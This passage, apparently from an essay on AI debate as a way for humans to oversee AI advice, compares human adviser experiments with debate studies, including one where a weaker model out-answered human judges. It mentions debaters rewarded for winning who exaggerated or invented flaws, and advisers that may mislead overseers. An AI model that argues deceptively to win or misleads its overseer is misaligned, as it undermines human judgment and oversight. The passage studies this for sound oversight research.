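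Arguments probably help too. The Trento receivers, who saw only numbers, did no better than chance when their two advisers pointed to different answers. Advisers in a debate always point to different answers, yet judges were right 58 to 88 percent of the time. An adviser who can argue, rather than only give a number, can mention a fact that the judge had not considered or that the other adviser left out. Similarly, most of the second adviser's contribution in the Arizona experiment came from new evidence.

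The two kinds of experiment agree in other ways. Rewarding advisers for winning led to exaggeration in Pittsburgh and to invented flaws in the training experiment. Judges trusted lone consultants too much, and so did receivers with their advisers in many of the laboratory games.

How much an overseer should want a debate also depends on what the debate is compared with. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85 percent of Carro and colleagues' questions correctly before reading any debate. A participant who copied its answers would have done far better than the 59 percent that people achieved after reading a debate. But copying a single adviser would do worse than reading a debate if that adviser were trying to mislead, and the overseer often can't tell whether it is.
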